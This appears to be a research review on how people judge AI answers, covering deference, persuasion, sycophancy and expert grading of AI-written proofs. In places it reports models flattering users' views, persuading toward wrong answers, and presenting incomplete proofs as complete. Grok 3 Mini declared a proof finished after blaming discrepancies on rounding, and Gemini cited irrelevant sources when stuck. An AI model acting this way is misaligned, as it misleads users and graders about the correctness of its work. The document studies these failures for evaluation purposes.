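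These research questions did not help. Participants who had them scored 73% and the others 74%, so both groups again finished slightly below the model. For the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Another ten people, who were not randomly assigned, did the web research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had GPT-4's answers, but another two scored only 50% and 58%. With only ten people, these scores are better evidence of how much individuals differ than of the AI's effect.

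More troublingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in a later group of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the same paper, quotes some of the participants' explanations. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Another did not understand the legal question well enough to decide and went with the AI because it was right more often than not.

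### Automation bias and confirmation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to information against it. It would lead people to accept an answer before looking for problems. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. During the research, it would lead someone who already leans towards the model's answer to search for support and give too much weight to what they find.

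Moving towards the model's answer at the start is not necessarily a bias. A person with no idea about a question, who hears that the model is usually right, ought to move towards its answer. The later rise in confidence is harder to defend. Someone who weighs a new finding correctly adjusts the log-odds that an answer is right by

log [ P(finding if the answer is right) / P(finding if the answer is wrong) ].

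A finding can make even a perfect reasoner more confident in a particular wrong answer. But for someone who knows how likely the finding would be if the answer were right and if it were wrong, confidence cannot rise on average across many wrong answers. Research should therefore make people less sure of wrong answers on average.

Confirmation bias can reverse this. Suppose a participant is 75% sure that a model's answer is right and finds a web page supporting one of its claims. Wrong answers also contain many true statements, so such a page might turn up for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. In that case, finding it should raise the participant's confidence only to 77%. If the participant assumes that such pages turn up for just 30% of wrong answers, their confidence rises to 90%. Finding no contradiction is similarly weak evidence when the participant doesn't know enough law to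 recognise one.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Only 12 of the answers were wrong, and the web may have been unusually misleading about those. The experiment also had no group randomly assigned to do the same research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of the subject. And neither bias explains why people in the chat experiment rejected so many right answers, as well as accepting too many wrong ones. One would expect both errors from people who mostly could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

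### What models know and what people think they know

The model's text may contain few usable clues. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users normally never see, with the probability that participants assigned to the same answer after reading the model's explanation.

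Each score here is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on their own answers, while participants scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the models had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

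Plain words could convey some of a model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions of their explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, participants' confidence more closely tracked whether the model's answer was correct. The participants' own answers were no more accurate, however. Someone warned that the model may be wrong still has to work out which other option is right.

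Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in Recchia's chat experiment, they would have done better by never overriding it.

### Experiments from 2026

Newer models often show their working, or a summary of it, which might help non-experts judge their answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with about 125 high-school graduates and problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and earned a small bonus for each correct verdict. Half the answers were wrong. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the published rates.

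| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% | 0.2 |
| A case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 0.4 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 0.4 |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 0.6 |
| A case for and a case against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that people judged answers poorly in every condition. Even with the best material, they got four verdicts in ten wrong, where guessing would get five wrong. The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people shown the full reasoning told them apart equally well. The full reasoning mainly made people more lenient, while the two-sided explanation made them stricter about wrong answers, lowering their acceptance of these from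 54% to 47%. That drop could easily be chance, because each rate rests on only about 100 judgements.

The honest verdict from someone who cannot check an answer is often "I don't know", but most of these experiments did not offer that option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that did. Participants with access to AI advice almost stopped using the option, even though the advice was usually wrong. With no money at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer of them right, and were about two and a half times as confident. Paying for accuracy undid part of the effect by making people more willing to admit that they didn't know. Payment can't give people knowledge they lack, though, and in Recchia's research experiment the participants who could earn the $15 bonus still did no better on average than the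 model.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on five sets of questions, using small language models as the judges. The most accurate models' explanations tended to help the judges least, mainly because the judges missed more of those models' wrong answers. This could be partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where anyone's errors are difficult to see. In the paper's small human comparison, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. Many could evidently solve the problems themselves, so the result is weak evidence about people who can't.

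### Is it a mistake to defer?

If a model is right 75% of the time and its user does little better than chance, deferring looks like the rational choice, and for someone who only wants the most likely answer it is. Acting on one's own verdict helps only under a demanding condition. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *t* the share of its right answers that the person approves and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the person approves. On a question with two options, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the person's accuracy is

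*m* × *t* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *f*),

which is higher than *m* only if

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *t*) > *m* / (1 − *m*).

If a model is right 75% of the time, people must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones to do better than accepting every answer. Recchia's chat participants rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. Non-experts therefore lose more by second-guessing a better model. Recchia and colleagues cite a consistent finding from a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone, and when the people were better, the two together did better than either.

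But deferring provides no check on the model. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts every answer from a model that is 90% accurate. That person's verdicts are also 90% accurate, but the person catches none of the model's errors. If the model's accuracy fell to 60% on a new kind of question, the person would still accept every answer. Such verdicts are also useless for training, because they give every answer the same score.

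Participants in these experiments had good reason to rely on the model because the researchers knew from an answer key that it was usually right, and told them so. Outside an experiment, someone has to check a model's answers before anyone can know that deferring to it is wise, and has to check again when the model or the questions change.

A non-expert's doubts can help show which answers an expert should check first. In Recchia's chat experiment, about 41% of the model's answers that participants rejected were wrong, compared with 20% of those they accepted. Most of the rejected answers were still right, so participants would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. But if they could have asked a lawyer or a doctor about a few of the questions, they should have started with the ones where the model's answer seemed wrong.

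## What wins approval without making an answer more correct

People who can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one still judge answers partly by features that don't affect correctness, such as tone or the author's name. Ideally, a test changes only one feature, which is easy with a label naming the author. Tone is harder to isolate, because a model instructed to sound unsure also makes fewer claims. Length is harder still, because a longer answer nearly always contains more content. When researchers can't change a feature alone, they have to measure what else changed, or collect many judgements of varied answers and estimate each feature's effect statistically.

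### Length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate answers from several models from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. The researchers did not deliberately vary length, so the longer answers may simply have been more helpful. Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raised only readers' confidence comes closer to isolating the effect of length.

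*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) limited how much an AI could write in a conversation, and the AI's persuasiveness fell to the level of human experts. Much of its advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it makes, which also predicted which human persuaders did better. So length may matter mainly because it leaves room for more apparent evidence. It is reasonable to be persuaded by more evidence if the evidence is sound, but a hurried reader can't check whether it is, as with the invented statistics about open access.

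### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested tone by adding a hidden instruction to the model's input. One version told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and another told it to answer cautiously, as if it did not know the topic. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instruction marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample themselves, as "experts", to estimate how many answers really had errors. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

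| Instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the experts. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at 60 pence per pair of answers, most probably didn't check much.

The model wrote new answers for each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. The expert figures are meant to account for this, but they are unreliable because the experts knew the hypothesis and checked only about 60 answers in each style. Chance could explain much of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%, but it could hardly explain why experts found errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers and crowdworkers in only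 2.2%.

### Fluency and formatting

Nearly all answers from language models are fluent, and crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study found faulty grammar or spelling in only about 1% of answers. But a general impression of quality can still affect more specific judgements. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. The instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so the mismatch shouldn't have mattered. Yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers. If a bad impression caused this, a good one presumably makes people mark fewer errors.

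De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, turned transcripts of 51 debates, between a person and a model or between two models, into audio with two similar voices. Listeners could not see spelling or layout, but on average 7 of the 15 still changed their minds in each debate. Polished text is evidently not necessary for persuasion. The study can't show how much it adds, because no comparable group read the transcripts. Neither study tested formatting alone, which would be easy to do by showing the same answer with and without its headings and bullet points.

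### Agreement with the reader

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear or already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether people prefer sycophantic answers. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer, with the other features held constant. No single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer.

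Agreement is not a fault when the user is right, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account. They used a model judge to sort users' claims by validity and to score how far each answer agreed with them. In a check, its verdicts matched people's in about 92% of cases. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in two of the three sets of comparisons and 52% of the time in the third. (These percentages leave out ties, which were the most common outcome.)

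The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena votes on valid factual claims, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 14 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. This gap was 8 points for contested factual claims, but 23 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. In another dataset, from annotators in five countries, the gap for such invalid claims was slightly negative. Preferences for agreement therefore depend a good deal on who judges and what they think their task is. A small average preference can also hide a strong one on questions where the user needs correcting.

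These comparisons use answers that already existed, so the agreeable ones may have been better in other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, deliberately varied agreement in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. Cheng and colleagues took replies in which GPT-4o had sided with the person, then had it write opposite verdicts in the same style, using the Reddit users' arguments. The arguments had to change with the verdict, so the replies differed in more than agreement.

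Across the three experiments, participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In one experiment, making replies warmer and more casual without changing their content had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so people seem to have liked the agreement itself and not just a friendly manner.

In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. The critical version therefore condemned people whatever they described. Some of them had presumably behaved well, so they had good reason to rate it lower. A neutral version would have helped, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

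### The label

In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 participants chose between a person's answer and a model's answer to popular questions from sites such as Quora. Only some of them saw labels showing which was which. Both groups preferred the AI answers, so the title overstates the effect of the labels, which made participants only slightly more likely to choose the human answer. If 40% would choose it without labels, the paper's estimate implies that about 43% would choose it with them.

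Even this small effect is uncertain, because the paper's standard errors group participants by gender, which leaves too few groups for them to be reliable. The AI answers were also 22% to 50% longer on average, depending on the model. That may help explain why people preferred them, but it doesn't explain the effect of the labels, since both experimental groups chose from the same answers.

Labels made a much larger difference when people judged reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Everyone judged comments from the same collection, but each participant saw either no authorship label or the same one of four labels on every comment.

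| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments got about 3.8 whatever the label. The human label therefore shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so participants weren't marking AI down. They were giving people credit for bad reasoning, and they were about as confident in their ratings as those who saw the AI label. (Three language models given the same task hardly reacted to the labels.)

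Nahar and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the human label as a shortcut, and those who saw it did finish about three minutes sooner. Readers may also be more charitable to a fellow human and fill in the missing steps of a short comment. Neither explanation makes clear why the human label had no effect on sound comments.

The audio debates offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved changed their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in each of the two groups that knew. Each group had only five people, so one or two impressionable listeners could account for much of the difference.

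### Arguing for right and wrong answers

These features would matter little if wrong answers were much harder to argue for than right ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and most quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

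The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for. The last column gives d′, the measure of skill, with each such choice counted as an approval.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.4 |
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.3 |

Quiz takers could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether Claude or a human was trying to persuade them. Claude mainly made them more likely to agree. Since about half the arguments were for wrong answers, this lowered their accuracy to about 71%, compared with 75% with a human (both inferred from the figures). They would have done better with Claude only if it had argued for the right answer at least three-quarters of the time.

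Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Claude's messages also expressed more conviction than the humans' messages, which may explain part of its advantage, but Liu and colleagues did not vary conviction separately.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes work in which researchers randomly assigned different instructions to models discussing politics, then measured how many claims the models made, how accurate those claims were, and participants' final views on the issue. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who selects for persuasion can therefore get more false claims without asking for them.

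De Wynter and Yuan go further and argue that models can persuade people without understanding the debate. They asked four models to identify and score the arguments in the transcripts, and the models' verdicts agreed poorly with those of human annotators. This is weak evidence about the debaters, because different models did the scoring, and all of them date from 2024 or early 2025. The annotators also did not agree well with each other on who had won (kappa = 0.41). Even so, persuading an audience is a poor test of a speaker's understanding, because listeners can change their minds without checking anything.

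### When a cue is fair evidence

Relying on such features can be reasonable. People who know a subject often write about it at greater length and with more confidence, so a reader who can't check the content has good reason to consider both. In Hosking and colleagues' small sample, the experts found factual errors in 19% of the answers in complex language and 25% of those in simple language. A cue's usefulness depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones.

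Suppose that 60% of the answers on a website are right, and that 80% of the right answers have citations but only 40% of the wrong ones do, because it is hard to find a source for something false. An answer with citations is 75% likely to be right. Now suppose that the writers start using a tool that adds plausible citations to anything. Every answer now has citations, so an answer with citations is only 60% likely to be right. Readers who learned the old pattern will still think it is 75% likely to be right.

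The citations were informative because they were harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. Length was always a weaker cue, since a long answer takes a person about as much effort to write whether or not it is true, but it could at least show that the writer had taken some trouble. Language models make long answers almost effortless to produce, and they can invent citations. Confidence is just as easy to add. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a single instruction made the models sound more certain without giving them any new knowledge.

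A cue that is easy to produce can still be useful if someone makes sure that it correlates with correctness, as when a model's expressions of doubt match its internal probability. Checkable claims are useful for a similar reason, but only if somebody checks them.

A model's agreement is poor evidence that a user is right if the model has already read the user's opinion, because its answer isn't independent. Sharma and colleagues found that when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of one model, LLaMA 2, fell by as much as 27%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which what users see depends on what they already believe. If the model would have agreed whether or not they were right, its agreement shouldn't make them more confident. Yet in experiments the paper reviews, users trusted sycophantic models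 more and thought them less biased. A model's agreement is better evidence when the user asks the question before giving an opinion.

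## Experts grading AI proofs of contest and course problems

Someone who knows enough mathematics can check a proof directly instead of going by its length or tone. The grader first has to establish what the theorem assumes, what it concludes and which cases it covers. Otherwise the grader may accept a proof of a slightly different statement, such as the converse. The grader then follows the argument line by line. At each step, according to *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), the reader decides whether the step needs a justification, works out which one the author had in mind, and judges whether it holds.

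Readers have to work out justifications because no readable proof spells everything out. A grader must therefore also decide which omissions to accept. Authors leave out what they expect the reader to supply easily, often with a word like "clearly". The same word can cover a step for which the author has no argument, as in this invented proof:

> *Theorem.* The product of any four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24.
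>
> *Proof.* Among four consecutive whole numbers there is always a multiple of 2, a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 4. Their product is therefore divisible by 2, by 3 and by 4. Clearly, it is then divisible by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

The theorem is true, but the last sentence relies on a false rule, since 12 is divisible by 2, 3 and 4 but not by 24. The false rule resembles a correct one, which requires that no two of the divisors share a factor greater than 1. A grader who knows the correct rule may assume it applies without noticing that 2 and 4 share such a factor. Trying examples of the theorem won't expose the mistake, because 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 both work, so the grader has to test the "clearly" sentence separately.

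A grader who finds the mistake still has to decide how much it matters. One remark is enough to repair the proof. Two of the four numbers are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8 as well as by 3. The grading rules in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) distinguish *fatal* errors, which break the whole chain of reasoning, from *recoverable* ones, which a minor correction can fix without changing the strategy. The mistake here looks recoverable, although a grader could object that the false sentence covers the only difficult part of the theorem.

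### How mathematicians read short proofs

Inglis and Alcock showed six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students. Participants could take as long as they wanted while a camera tracked their eye movements.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake: muddled algebra | 0 | 9 |
| Clear mistake: assumes the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
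| Clear mistake: false claim about primes | 0 | 8 |
| Proof by contradiction, untidily written | 7 | 11 |
| Direct proof that skips the main step | 5 | 4 |
| Calculus proof with unstated assumptions | 6 | 11 |

No mathematician accepted any of the three clearly flawed proofs. The students accepted them 28 times out of 54, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof about primes relies on the claim that any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

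The two groups spent about the same time reading, but students spent 55% of it on formulas and mathematicians 45%. Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, they went back and forth particularly often where a line needed a justification that the proof didn't state. That fits the account of checking as a search for missing justifications, though eye movements can't show what a reader was thinking. Readers may also correctly reject a proof without a successful search. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which six of 13 mathematics undergraduates rejected a flawed proof, only two of them for sound mathematical reasons.

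The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three proofs. Some may have noticed problems that others missed, but their comments suggest that they disagreed at least partly because they had different standards. One objected that the calculus proof didn't make clear how it defined the exponential function. Another thought the proof was probably valid but worried about its hidden assumptions.

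In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single calculus argument was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more lenient than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept to their verdict even after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians therefore seem to have disagreed about what a proof may leave out, because if those who accepted the argument had simply overlooked a mistake, more of them would probably have conceded it.

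Mathematicians tend to agree about typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), agreement on the ordinary textbook proofs was above 98%, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one.

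Graders also excuse different things depending on who they think wrote the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a student or a mathematician. This is sensible up to a point, because a mathematician who skips a step could probably fill it in, but it is much less clear whether graders should assume the same of a language model.

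### The Open Proof Corpus

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) instructed the models not to skip steps. They therefore told graders to assume that a model couldn't derive any step that it called trivial but that wasn't immediately obvious.

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six language models. Most of the problems come from contests for school students and about 16% from contests for undergraduates. The 13 judges had either competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Over four weeks they marked each proof correct or incorrect, with a short justification. They didn't know which model had written each proof, and they could consult an official solution when there was one. They could decline to grade a proof, or flag a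 verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

Judges marked a proof correct if it would have earned at least 5 of the 7 points in a contest. They could therefore accept a proof with a small calculation error, an easy special case left out, or a skipped step that was easy to fill in. They had to reject proofs that left out long calculations, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that nobody could quickly find online. The invented proof about 24 would probably have failed, because it uses "clearly" for a step that isn't obvious.

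The judges marked 43% of the proofs correct. This figure is a poor measure of how good the models were, because Dekoninck and colleagues kept adjusting the mix of problems so that models would solve about half. It is an even poorer guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Graders had to read the arguments because models sometimes reached the right answer without a valid proof. In a separate comparison on problems with a numerical answer, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, but that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 8%.

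### From agreement to an error rate

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. If they approved 43% of this sample too, chance alone would produce 51% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.80. The two doctors who checked sentences about surgery for FindTheFlaws had a kappa of 0.58.

Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. They use the agreement formula for judges whose errors are unrelated, which they state as an assumption. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 11%:

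0.096 = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 0.5), so *p* ≈ 0.108.

The difference is larger still for verdicts on which both judges agreed. About 0.3% of those would be wrong if the judges' errors were unrelated, and nearly 7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Nobody measured the correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Zero seems too optimistic, because the judges had competed in similar contests and two judges grading the same proof could read the same official solution.

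The formula also treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections alike, but when the project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements, most had arisen because a judge overlooked an error. Clearer rules wouldn't have prevented those. Others came from misunderstandings or ambiguous instructions, which Dekoninck and colleagues could correct.

In the extreme case, judges would never reject a sound proof, but each would independently miss a share *m* of the flawed ones. Judges rejected 57% of all proofs, so two judges would disagree on 2 × *m* × 57% of the total. Setting this equal to 9.6% gives a miss rate of about 8%. The overall error rate is still about 5%, but all the errors are among the proofs marked correct, about 12% of which are flawed. That share rises to 27% if the judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5. These figures are rough because not every disagreement came from an oversight, but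 someone who uses the corpus as an answer key should trust "incorrect" more than "correct".

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began to show them a summary of each proof by OpenAI's o4-mini, with up to four possible problems. The researchers instructed o4-mini to flag anything doubtful but not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have made both judges of a proof more likely to miss the same flaw if o4-mini had not listed it.

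To test for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often its verdicts matched the judges' before and after the lists were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that the lists had not biased the judges. The result rules out a large shift towards the model's opinion, but the test is fairly weak because the mix of problems was changing from day to day, which could hide a change in agreement. Agreement should also have risen if the lists had helped judges catch many errors that o4-mini could see, even without any bias. Either the lists helped less than the judges thought, or the comparison wasn't sensitive enough to detect their effect. Showing the lists for a random half of the proofs would have given a clearer answer. Dekoninck and colleagues did leave the lists out of experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, where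 it would have influenced both the choice and the grading.

Automatic graders are not yet an easy substitute for experts: *QEDBench* (2026) describes the standard ones as correlating poorly with expert judgement.

### Why partial credit lowers agreement

Human graders agree much less often when they award points. For *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two people independently grade 57 calculus quizzes from the University of California, Irvine, using the same detailed rubric. Each quiz had the same three questions, for a total of 171 answers. The two graders gave exactly the same score about 45% of the time, and many of their other scores differed by more than one level.

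Calculus quizzes aren't necessarily twice as hard to grade as olympiad proofs, because the quizzes were graded in points, while judges in the Open Proof Corpus gave one of two verdicts. Two judges who would have given a proof 5 and 7 points could still agree that it was correct, but on a points scale any difference counts as disagreement. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth one point each, and two graders agree on any one criterion 85% of the time. If their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all five for only 44% of answers (0.85⁵). They give the same total only about half the time, even including cases where their differences cancel out.

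Graders also have to score incomplete work, and reasonable rubrics can give it different scores. In Yu and colleagues' study, one student had to find the local maximum value of *x*/(*x*² + 9). The student made algebra mistakes in the derivative, found one of the two critical points, and never gave the maximum value. A teaching assistant using a rubric with a few broad categories gave the solution 2 points. An AI grader gave it 5, using a rubric that awarded separate credit for the derivative, the critical points, the classification and the final value. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible. Both graders would presumably have agreed that the solution was incorrect.

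Judges can therefore agree on yes-or-no verdicts while disagreeing considerably about quality. The 5-point threshold in the Open Proof Corpus doesn't remove this disagreement, because judges whose scores differ by a single point can still reach different verdicts on a proof near the threshold.

### How AI errors differ from students' errors

Teachers learn to grade by marking students' work, where mistakes are often easy to see. In Yu and colleagues' quizzes, one student wrote 3 + 2 = 6 at the end of a calculation, another left an integral unfinished, and a third tried the wrong substitution first and left it above the correct solution. One of the flawed proofs in Inglis and Alcock's experiment used *n* for two different numbers in the same equation.

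The models in the Open Proof Corpus seldom wrote that they couldn't solve a problem, although they had been instructed that admitting uncertainty was much better than making an incorrect claim. Dekoninck and colleagues found such an admission in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those. A grader therefore usually sees what looks like a complete solution, whether or not the model found a proof.

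AI proofs can contain the same kinds of mistakes as students' proofs. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a model judge identified a proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro that assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove, as did one of Inglis and Alcock's flawed proofs. AI and student proofs differ most clearly in presentation, but the evidence for this comes from examples rather than from counting students' and models' errors on the same problems.

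The graders' notes on the Open Proof Corpus describe an error DeepSeek's R1 made when trying to prove that a certain sum was at least 2. R1 showed that the sum was at least 3 − *S*/3 for another expression *S*, and correctly showed that *S* was at least 3. It then concluded that the sum was at least 3 − 1 = 2. But a larger *S* makes 3 − *S*/3 smaller, so this bound is at most 2 and the conclusion doesn't follow. Each inequality looks familiar, and a grader who doesn't check the direction of the last one will probably accept the proof.

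In a geometry problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the base of a triangle with two equal sides, then picked the wrong pair of angles as equal. It also cited a geometry problem from the 2004 olympiad shortlist in more than 15 solutions, always where it seemed to be stuck. Often the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry, such as one about contestants queueing outside a restaurant. A grader who doesn't look up the source could mistake such a citation for knowledge of the literature.

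xAI's Grok 3 Mini had to prove a statement about all triangles whose angles are less than 90°. It considered the equilateral triangle, reported calculations for specific examples, and put the numerical discrepancies down to rounding errors. It then appealed to the "symmetry of the configuration" and declared the statement proved for every such triangle.

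## Referees and proof checkers on research mathematics

Far fewer people can grade a research proof than a contest proof. A proof about von Neumann algebras, for example, may settle a question from an unfinished paper, and its graders have no marking scheme for deciding how much a gap matters. In 2026 a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on such questions in a project called First Proof. They ran three rounds and changed the judging each time.

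### A first round without grades

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and they kept the answers encrypted for a week in February while anyone could try the questions on an AI system. They set no grading scheme. An expert has to read each solution to judge whether it is right, because a correct proof or counterexample may differ from the one they found.

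Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board. Language models together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much a mathematician had helped. OpenAI, which published an internal model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), also wrote that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

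### Thirty referees in June

In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. Four systems attempted ten new problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were university-built *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Technical errors left one harness without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions, each up to 12 pages long. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, and two or three specialists read each one during a meeting at Harvard.

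The referees had four grades to choose from:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that the author can readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but repairing a flaw would take significant effort.
- *Reject*: nobody can clearly salvage the strategy.

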